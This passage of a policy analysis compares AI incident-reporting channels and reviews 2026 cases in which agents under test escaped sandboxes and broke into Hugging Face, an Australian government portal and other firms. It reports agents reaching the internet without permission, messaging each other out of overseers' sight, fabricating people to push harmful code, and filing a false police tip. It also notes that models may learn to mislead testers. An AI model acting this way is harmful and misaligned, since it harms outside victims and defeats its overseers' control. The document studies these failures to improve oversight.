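"Uninstructed" also excludes actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding a command in a web page the agent reads. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects to this exclusion. The article also complains that the guidance is written mainly for AI laboratories and gives little help to the organisations whose systems the agents enter.

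One reason for the exclusion is that an agent that goes beyond its task unprompted needs a different remedy from one that an outsider has tricked. The second event may also still be reportable as a cyberattack. But engineers studying how agents get past controls would learn from both. The complaint about victims is stronger, because a victim's own logs can provide evidence that the agent could not have altered. The TechRadar piece advises companies to keep such logs out of an agent's reach and to check the agent's account of its actions.

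### Telling victims, agencies and the public

The last three of the ten practices concern reporting. According to a summary in the National Law Review, a company should first notify anyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including organisations the agent only passed through to reach its target. It should give their response teams a timeline and transcripts. It should also share lessons with other firms involved, such as its evaluation and infrastructure providers.

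Government agencies are the next recipients. The company should meet any legal duty to report and can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a description of the compromised computer alone would not explain the failure.

The final practice covers sharing information with the public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes it as sharing details where appropriate and as early as feasible. In the National Law Review's narrower summary, companies should share information publicly when and where required. On that reading, the practice would add nothing to a company's existing duties, and even the broader reading leaves the company to decide what is appropriate.

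A voluntary report would not automatically become public. If a journalist requested one under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency could probably withhold much of it as confidential commercial information, especially if it had promised the company confidentiality. The Supreme Court's 2019 decision in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media made it easier for agencies to keep such promises.

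Keeping an incident report from journalists does not protect a company from plaintiffs or prosecutors. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, which is useful to them as well as to other engineers. The federal document does not discuss legal privilege, so the National Law Review recommends that companies consider having lawyers direct their investigations to preserve whatever protection exists. This is sensible for a company that may face a lawsuit, but it could also make the record harder to share. The October guidance gives AI companies nothing comparable to the protection that Air Force safety investigators can promise witnesses before they testify.

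MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its general guide to computer incidents and is considering a separate part on AI misuse and malfunctions. NIST also plans to study what AI companies need to report incidents and share information. It has set no deadlines for this work. People at a NIST workshop identified a conflict between preserving a user's prompts for investigators and protecting the private information in them.

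### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on 4 October 2026. Within days, after Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had acted outside their instructions, the task force told AI developers that they must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Axios, reports that the task force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. The task force did not specify how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident.

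The task force also had no reporting process. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing one. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* quotes the White House as saying the process should provide "early warnings and systemized notifications to the government" about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and other problems. The request covers attacks on models as well as models that misbehave on their own, so it is wider than the definition that the three agencies published the next day.

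It is unclear whether Michael's process will become law. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Two days later, Clayton cited the Anthropic disclosures as an example of why the group was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in early February 2027 if the count began on 4 October.

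Michael's assignment is to get information to the government. Others may not see it, because a defence official has more reason than most to treat a weakness in a model as a military secret. Congress could also create a narrower reporting duty. One Senate bill would require big AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### SAFE, a proposed exchange between companies

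On 4 August 2026, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chipmaker NVIDIA published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, analyse them together and promptly notify any affected organisations. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, said that companies often investigate such incidents internally without sharing the lessons.

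SAFE's reviews would cover the model, the tools an agent could use, the monitoring around it and the people operating it. An agent's mistake, like a person's mistake of connecting an oxygen tube to an intravenous line, may be easier to prevent by changing the surroundings in which it happens.

The exchange could publish some of what it learned, including tests and detection rules that other companies could use. NASA similarly removes pilots' names from reports and publishes the accounts. Unlike readers of those accounts, companies using a detection rule would know what to look for, but neither they nor the public would learn how the original failure happened.

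Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because break-ins get into the news but nobody publishes an account of an agent that probed a boundary and failed. He also points out that ordinary software reporting fits agents badly. A software company can give a flaw a number and issue a patch, but an agent's behaviour may vary from one run to the next and have no simple fix.

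NASA could attract reports because the FAA agreed to limit its penalties. An industry group cannot make that kind of promise for a regulator or a court. SAFE's backers say they want to focus on learning instead of blame, but also that the exchange would respect existing legal and contractual duties. A company that reported a critical safety incident to SAFE would still have to report it to California.

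The group resembles INPO more closely, since its members would supply the information and use the results. But American nuclear companies believed that one bad accident could ruin all of them, and INPO could put pressure on a small circle of chief executives. The 120 technology organisations seem less able to put the same pressure on each other, particularly when many of them compete. The draft does promise independent governance, though, with no single vendor able to control the findings.

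### Databases that depend on the press

Anyone can read the public databases of AI incidents, but the people who maintain them usually have no access to companies' own records. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches reputable news outlets for incidents, which it defines as events where harm has happened. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that could have caused harm, but only after they become public.

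The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also accept submissions from the public, and the AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage them to send more. Public submissions can reveal problems that a company's software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. That study covered service failures inside companies, so it does not show how many incidents reach a public database.

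These collections are useful for finding examples and recurring types of harm. Like other report counts, they are a poor basis for estimating how often failures happen. The number of entries depends partly on what journalists find interesting. If an agent escaped its test environment at night and was back under control by morning, the incident would probably not appear unless the developer chose to disclose it.

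Researchers also have trouble comparing the entries. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, some based on cause and others on harm, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. There is also no agreed way to count a single faulty model that harms many people, so one database could treat it as one incident and another as hundreds. The nuclear researchers who compiled their own list of costly accidents faced similar problems, but they could at least check many events against regulators' documents.

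### How one event would fit each channel

Suppose a company tests an agent on a copy of a warehouse's ordering system. The agent finds the real system and orders $3,000 worth of parts from a supplier. A company employee notices the next day and cancels the order before anything ships or any money changes hands, and nobody is hurt.

This would probably be a control incident under the federal guidance, so the company should tell the supplier and could send a report to NIST and the NSA. The White House would expect to hear about it immediately. SAFE, if it were operating, would accept a confidential report. California and New York would not require a report unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. In Europe, the event would not count as a serious incident because it caused no serious harm. The AI Incident Database could list it as a near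 harm only if someone made it public.

| Channel | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Who else may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident (New York uses the same definition) | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | Other state bodies and the federal government; no public-records access; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
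| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority | Authorities, under confidentiality rules |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | Authorities, under confidentiality rules |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance (voluntary) | Control incidents and near misses | No fixed number of days | Affected parties, NIST and the NSA | The public, where the company considers it appropriate |
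| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | The federal government; process still under design in October 2026 | Undecided |
| SAFE (draft) | AI security incidents and near misses | "Timely" notice to affected organisations | The exchange | Possibly everyone, for tests and guidance drawn from the reports |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | None | The database's editors | Everyone |
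| OECD monitor | Harm covered by reputable news outlets | None | Nobody files a report; the monitor searches the news | Everyone |

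## What the AI incidents disclosed in 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into several companies and an Australian government website, and sent unwanted forms to public authorities. The accounts of these events are the first sizeable set of failure records from companies that train frontier models. Most include enough dates to work out how long an event went unnoticed and how long the people affected waited to be told.

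Most of the break-ins happened during tests of a model's hacking ability. Testers often switch off safeguards that the released product would have, to find out the most a model can do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where researchers store and share AI models and data. On 16 July it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes how an autonomous agent entered part of the company's systems and reached some internal data and credentials. It had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

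Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on an OpenAI model left the environment for a hacking test they were taking and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July an alert about odd behaviour inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and called Hugging Face, whose evidence matched theirs. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had gone public. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing there was "no malicious intent".

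In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity and described its findings as preliminary, but did not mention that staff had seen earlier signs. Three days later, Helen Toner of Georgetown University called for far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

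The detail came on 26 August in a technical report, where OpenAI listed the signs its staff had missed:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, fixed the weakness and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

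The May observation was a precursor that came 46 days before the break-in began. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the agents' messages meant. Something similar happened after Davis-Besse, where the engineers who understood the warning were not in charge of the operators' instructions. No outside reader could have corrected OpenAI in time, because the warning had not reached the right people inside the company. But other developers can now check their own logs for the same signs, which they could not have done from the July announcement.

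### Searches through old logs

Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, citing OpenAI's announcement two days earlier as the reason. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an outside tester, the security company Irregular, had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were offline, so the models generally mistook real companies for part of the exercise. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

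Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the three organisations on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July. It had reached only two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

After reporting three cases in July, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The incident happened in January and went unnoticed for at least six months, until Anthropic discovered it in August. The company published it on 9 September. Anthropic had described its July account as its current understanding, so the later addition is to its credit, but the first count depended heavily on where it had looked.

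Irregular also tested models for other developers, and it told the affected ones about the problem in late July. Meta's incident was the first of these to become public. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* cites a report by The Information that a Meta model had entered an unnamed company's systems and altered them. Meta confirmed the incident and promised a full retrospective. It attributed the incident to a mistake by its testing partner, according to *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026).

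Google waited longer to disclose its incident. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had the story, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). By Google's account, the model stopped after identifying the companies as real. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 adds, in *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*, that Google had investigated and had informed the systems' owners and federal agencies. The president of Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, criticised Google for disclosing late and for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly.

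### The British government's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found its incident independently of anyone else's disclosure. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all related tests within about an hour. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute briefed authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the same day.

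AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

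The AISI staff had deliberately allowed internet access, so this was not an escape. They acknowledged being slow to reconsider that choice as models improved, configuring some tasks wrongly, and having no system designed to monitor tests as they ran. The maintainer and a member of the public who opened a suspicious file safely had helped contain the incident. These admissions are more useful to other testers than a bare statement that an agent misbehaved, because they may have made the same choices.

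### Medicare statistics, visa forms and a murder tip

Three other incidents began with ordinary tasks rather than hacking exercises. In June, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. When a website blocked its access to some information, the agent broke into the system behind Australia's Medicare statistics portal. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the break-in happened on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and told the agency on 10 September. The agent had read non-public files, but the government said it had not accessed anyone's medical data.

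After its agents breached Australian government websites, OpenAI sent a notice to a public mailbox that researchers use to report software flaws. The agency that received the notice took five days to pass it to Australia's signals intelligence service, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted on 29 September that it should have told the government sooner. OpenAI also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026).

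OpenAI published its long technical report on the Hugging Face incident 15 days after discovering the Australian breach and 15 days before informing Australia. A company can therefore report a publicly known incident in detail and still be slow to tell the victim of another.

Anthropic disclosed the other two incidents in October, along with several more unintended actions. In one, a model was meant to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. Hoefer recounts that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

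In the other incident, a model practising tasks on randomly chosen websites told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police system marked the message as spam, so no detective saw it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

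### How long each incident stayed unknown

The numbers in brackets are days since the event. If only the month of an event is known, the count starts from the last day of that month, so the true delay may be up to 30 days longer.

| Incident | Event | Tester or developer found it | Affected party informed | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 11 July | 19 July (8) | 20 July (9) | 16 July, by the victim (5); 21 July, by OpenAI (10) |
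| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | By 24 July (85) | 27 July, two of three organisations reached by 30 July (88) | 30 July (91) |
| AISI's hacking test | From 25 July | 28 July (3) | Before 4 August | 4 August (10) |
| Google's three break-ins | May | Late July (at least 51) | By 18 September | 18 September (110) |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August (54) | 10 September (84) | 23 September (97) |
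| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September (72) | 7 October (81) | 9 October (83) |

The widely reported figures of 72 days for Philadelphia and 84 for Australia are both correct, but they measure different things. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the Philadelphia incident and another nine to tell the police, so the full delay was 81 days. The 84 days for Australia cover the full delay, including the 30 days OpenAI knew about the breach before it informed the victim. After discovery, OpenAI took more than three times as long as Anthropic to inform the victim.

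In most of these cases, more time passed before discovery than after it. If California's limit of 15 days from discovery had covered notifying victims, Australia would have been notified after at most 69 days instead of 84, but Philadelphia could still have waited 81. Closer monitoring would have saved more time. Anthropic concluded that watching its test logs in real time would have revealed the faulty setup sooner, and AISI's general security monitoring detected its incident in three days, though it wasn't designed for that purpose.

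The date of discovery is also less definite than it looks in a table. The Hugging Face entry starts from the break-in on 11 July, but OpenAI's staff had already known for weeks that agents were reaching the internet. If the federal definition of a control incident had been in force, someone might have had to decide in May whether that behaviour was significant enough to count as one.

### Who noticed

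Victims discovered few of these incidents. Hugging Face discovered one, using its own AI tools to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions, and the research group Epoch AI discovered another in October. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of reporting by BleepingComputer, describes how about 40 agents run by another research company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website on 20 October. The story appeared on 16 November, 27 days later. Although both victims have technical expertise, neither could tell from its own evidence which model was involved, and Epoch AI had to rely on Trajectory Labs for the answer.

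The other victims had less chance of finding out for themselves what had happened. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Philadelphia's filter stopped the false tip, but the police had no reason to suspect an AI company until Anthropic contacted them. Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI's email. For events like these, the developer or its tester may hold the only record that explains what happened.

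Nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered. In a letter of 2 September, US congressman Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had not answered his question about how many times in the past year its internally used models had acted outside their authorised limits. Casar (2026) also pointed out that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents.

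### Below California's threshold

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising given the law's wording. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

Only the rule on models that deceive their developer was open to interpretation. OpenAI's agents bypassed technical barriers and left messages that the responsible managers did not know about, which is not clearly deception. A developer that interpreted the rule in its own favour could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

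State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought the omission was a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, and Wiener said he should have accepted the original draft. Newsom later asked agencies to consider adding loss-of-control incidents, a request that concerns the same omission.

OpenAI notified European Union authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. The notification did not oblige the EU to commission an independent investigation or OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers. OpenAI's own account was public by then or soon afterwards, so it is unclear what the notification added for anyone outside the authorities.

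OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. An OpenAI spokesperson called the breach "a serious incident" but said the suit was completely without merit.

### One disclosure led to others

There is good evidence that publication helped people find more incidents. Anthropic said it searched its logs because of OpenAI's announcement, and Google said Irregular reviewed its tests because of Hugging Face. Those reviews uncovered Anthropic's first three incidents and Google's three. Irregular also alerted Meta to a break-in that it traced to the same fault in the test setup. At least six of these seven incidents came to light because someone had read about another company's failure. This is more direct evidence of learning from others than the airline studies could offer, because Anthropic described what prompted its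 search and when it acted.

The case for publication has limits. For its first search, Anthropic needed to know only that models in a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet. OpenAI could have told it that privately, as Irregular later told Google and Meta. The full technical report arrived more than a month after Anthropic had finished that search, so it could not have contributed to the search's success.

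Hugging Face could not have relied on a private call in the same way, because it did not know whose agents had attacked it. By publishing, it told whoever was responsible that a victim was looking for them. OpenAI still took four days to make the connection, and it did so by following an alert from its own network rather than by recognising its agents in the published description. A confidential exchange that included every major developer might have worked just as well, but the SAFE exchange was only a draft plan, published in August.

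The response to each disclosure also depended on somebody choosing to act. The NRC gave the operators of 104 reactors 90 days to explain whether they shared Byron's weakness. No regulator made AI developers search their logs after 21 July. Anthropic searched its own voluntarily and urged others to do the same, but a less willing company could have read the same announcement and done nothing.

### What companies kept back

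The other reading of the year is that the public learned only what companies chose to tell it. Google's case fits this best. Irregular had told the affected developers by the end of July, so Google knew for at least seven weeks before it publicly confirmed anything, and by then a newspaper had already found out. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* accused Google of keeping quiet for months. Meta also confirmed its incident after a press report.

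But the claim does not hold for every incident. Hugging Face and the Australian government made their own announcements, and AISI revealed the behaviour of two other organisations' models. GovAI lists independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators, as well as AI firms, among the sources from which the public learned of incidents. None of the incidents in the table first became public through a mandatory reporting system.

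Companies had mixed incentives to be open. Anthropic's July disclosure brought letters from Congress, and its October account drew an angry statement from the police. Google avoided such scrutiny for seven weeks, then was criticized further for the delay. This is the old conflict between learning and accountability, and a few months of disclosures is too little evidence to tell which pressure will prove stronger. Anthropic has so far kept publishing after the criticism.

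The details a company omits from a disclosure can matter as much as when it publishes. Anthropic promised a lightly redacted transcript of one of its July incidents but withheld the transcripts of the others to protect the organisations involved. Casar objected that outsiders could not test the company's claim that the safeguards on released models would have prevented the break-ins. He also asked again, as he had in his August letter, whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen anything odd in the tests before 23 July. This time he could cite OpenAI's admission that its staff had noticed such behaviour in May.

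An independent reader with access to private material can check some things that the public cannot. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, METR judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

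## Which lessons from nuclear, aviation and military reporting apply to AI

Nuclear, aviation and military reporting each depended on conditions that may not exist elsewhere. For example, INPO's members shared a fear of an accident, NASA had no power over pilots, and the military faced an enemy ready to exploit weapon faults. AI companies work under only some of these conditions, so copying any one arrangement whole would probably fail.

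| Feature | Older fields | AI | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of operators | Few nuclear companies, many pilots | Few frontier developers, very many users | Confidential sharing among developers, publication for everyone else |
| Shared reputation | Strong in nuclear power | Partial | Confidential sharing, weakly |
| Competition | Weak among US utilities when INPO began | Intense | Publication under a rule that binds every company |
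| Legal liability | Limited protection for pilots and military witnesses | Little protection so far | Confidential reporting |
| Neutral recipient | NASA | None with similar trust | Publication, until one exists |
| Detection by outsiders | Radar shows aircraft | The developer often has the only logs | Confidential reporting, with auditors who can read the logs |
| Copying by an attacker | A weapon fault could last for years | Varies with the fault | Temporary secrecy for technical details |

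### Few developers, many users

There are few enough frontier AI developers for an industry body like nuclear power's INPO. In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to a May 2026 Forum brief, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum reports concrete improvements at member companies but gives no examples in the brief.

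The agreement was 14 months old when OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Yet Anthropic said it searched its own logs because of OpenAI's public announcement, which came two months later. This does not prove that the private channel failed, because OpenAI's managers had not understood the warning and so could not have passed it on.

No private reporting group could include everyone who runs AI agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. The two were more concerned by a University of Toronto experiment than by the summer's break-ins. In June, researchers at the university showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and that the worm could change its strategy as it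 spread. When people run an open model on their own computers, its developer usually cannot see what happens and so has nothing to report.

These users need lessons they can read without joining anything, as Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, argues in *Safe for Whom?* on CircleID. If members of a closed network keep the lessons to themselves, outsiders will repeat mistakes the members already understand, and the consequences may eventually reach the members too.

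Collecting reports from so many people is also difficult. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time and a government agency only 10 percent. A person harmed by an AI agent would probably complain first to the company that sold the service, which may have built it on another company's model. The model's developer may never hear of the complaint unless the seller passes it on.

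### Rivals with a shared reputation

AI companies partly share a reputation. After incidents at a few of them, the White House created a task force to deal with all of them, and the leading companies signed a safety accord with the government. The accord is not legally binding. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian commentary in Delo, it also neither requires companies to notify regulators nor sets reporting deadlines.

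An AI company might win customers from a rival that has an accident, whereas nuclear companies had little to gain from each other's accidents. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary system would work for AI, partly because of competition, and they note that developers already withhold details of their models and training data that investigators may need. When the SAFE exchange appeared in draft in August, Cybersecurity Dive noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance behind it.

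Voluntary disclosure also penalises the more open company. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. Requiring every developer to disclose failures would reduce this disadvantage.

Insurance could give rival AI companies a financial reason to care about each other's failures. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that would enforce standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research. US nuclear companies already have a similar insurer. The proposal responds to a weakness of lawsuits, most of which end in settlements drafted by lawyers without an expert investigation. But an insurer would have no obvious reason to publish what it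 learned, so someone else would have to require it to.

### Immunity for companies

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's reporting system, which gives pilots limited immunity, as an example for AI. But SAFE's draft offers no legal protection to companies that report, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). SAFE's backers are relying on cybersecurity companies' habit of sharing information about threats.

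The US government has moved from threatening companies toward protecting those that report attacks. In October, its AI task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 12 November, task force members discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

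Reports differ on what the task force recommended. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, says the task force asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. The relief Geller describes would protect Hugging Face after a break-in like July's, while the version Bloomberg reports might also protect OpenAI.

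Immunity is harder to justify for a company than for a pilot. A pilot who mishears a clearance gains nothing and may die, whereas a company can save time and money by testing agents with weak safeguards while other people bear the damage. In a comment on Accascina's article, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, predicted that lawmakers and voters would resist immunity after the summer's disclosures.

A narrower promise, closer to the limited ones the FAA and the Air Force make, is easier to defend. Regulators could agree not to base a fine on a prompt and complete report of a near miss. They could still use evidence from other sources, and victims could still sue.

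GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which are legal protections for those who meet set conditions. A pilot makes sense because nobody has measured how many extra reports such protections would bring in. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy institute IAPS, also suggests safe harbours as part of regulation. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests something like a bond, which developers would pay up front and get back in stages if they take part in good faith.

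A rough calculation shows what protection would have to achieve. A company that thinks only about money will report an event if

*D < p × C*

where *D* is the cost of reporting it, *p* is the chance that someone else will discover it, and *C* is the cost of getting caught after hiding it. Suppose *C* is $1 million, California's maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident. If *p* is 5 percent, the company expects to lose only $50,000 by staying quiet, and the publicity from a report could easily cost more. Immunity reduces *D*. An auditor who reads the company's logs increases *p*, and at 50 percent the expected loss from hiding the event would be $500,000.

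The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out conscience and the loss of customers' trust, but it suggests that inspection could reduce the immunity a government has to offer. Under the accord, companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. How much this helps will depend on which records the auditors may read and whom they may tell.

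### No equivalent of NASA

Accascina reported himself to NASA after flying into the edge of restricted airspace in California. A controller had told him to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction and he thought he had been cleared to enter. He trusted NASA because it was a public body with no commercial interest in the outcome.

He finds no equivalent in SAFE's draft, which includes governments only as "non-controlling observers". He wants public institutions such as the OECD to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports. His precedent is the internet's naming system, which industry began to coordinate in 1998. Arguments over the legitimacy of that arrangement took almost 20 years to settle.

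In the US, NIST comes closest to NASA's position in aviation reporting, because it writes technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. But federal guidance directs the same voluntary reports to the NSA, and a defence official is designing the White House's reporting channel. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is also short of money, with an annual budget that Delo puts at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute.

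A neutral recipient may not be enough to earn reporters' trust. Wei and Heim point out that the FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which can vouch for the promises made to their members. AI companies have almost no unions, so an engineer who reports a failure would have to trust the employer or the government without a union to vouch for their promises.

### What outsiders can see and attackers can copy

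Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar even if its crew reports nothing. Flores, the reader who objected to immunity, thinks this independent check is the main difference between aviation and AI. His example is ROME, an agent that escaped during training at Alibaba. A cloud firewall flagged the activity, which staff at first took for an ordinary security problem. They traced it to their own agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records. Alibaba's researchers mentioned the escape in a passage of a much longer paper, and the press did not report it for months.

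As Accascina replied, SAFE would at least provide a common record, but it would contain only what companies had volunteered. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. Investigators therefore need logs that the model could not have changed, because its own account may be wrong.

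The danger of publishing an AI failure depends on how much the details would help an attacker. An attacker learns almost nothing from reading that a misunderstanding left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet. But OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Anyone with the exact steps could have attacked other companies the same way until the vendor fixed the flaw.

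The military argument for secrecy applies to those steps, but usually for much less time, since ordinary software is quicker to repair than a missile warning system. It is harder to judge how long a weakness in a model's behaviour should stay secret. Wei and Heim write that such failures are probabilistic and that developers may be unable to remove them from the model. People who have downloaded an open model may also never install a corrected version. Some prompts that defeat a safety rule may therefore need to stay confidential for longer than an ordinary software flaw, but this does not justify hiding that the failure happened.

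### Deciding what to report

GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. The Frontier Model Forum prefers to keep near-miss reporting voluntary. It fears that broad mandates would make serious reports harder to find among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings.

The Forum's concern is reasonable for minor anomalies, but the incidents of 2026 are a strong argument against excluding every near miss. A law that required reports only after harm would not have covered the signs OpenAI's staff saw in May. Wei and Heim find general agreement in the safety literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. Protecting them would remove part of the conflict.

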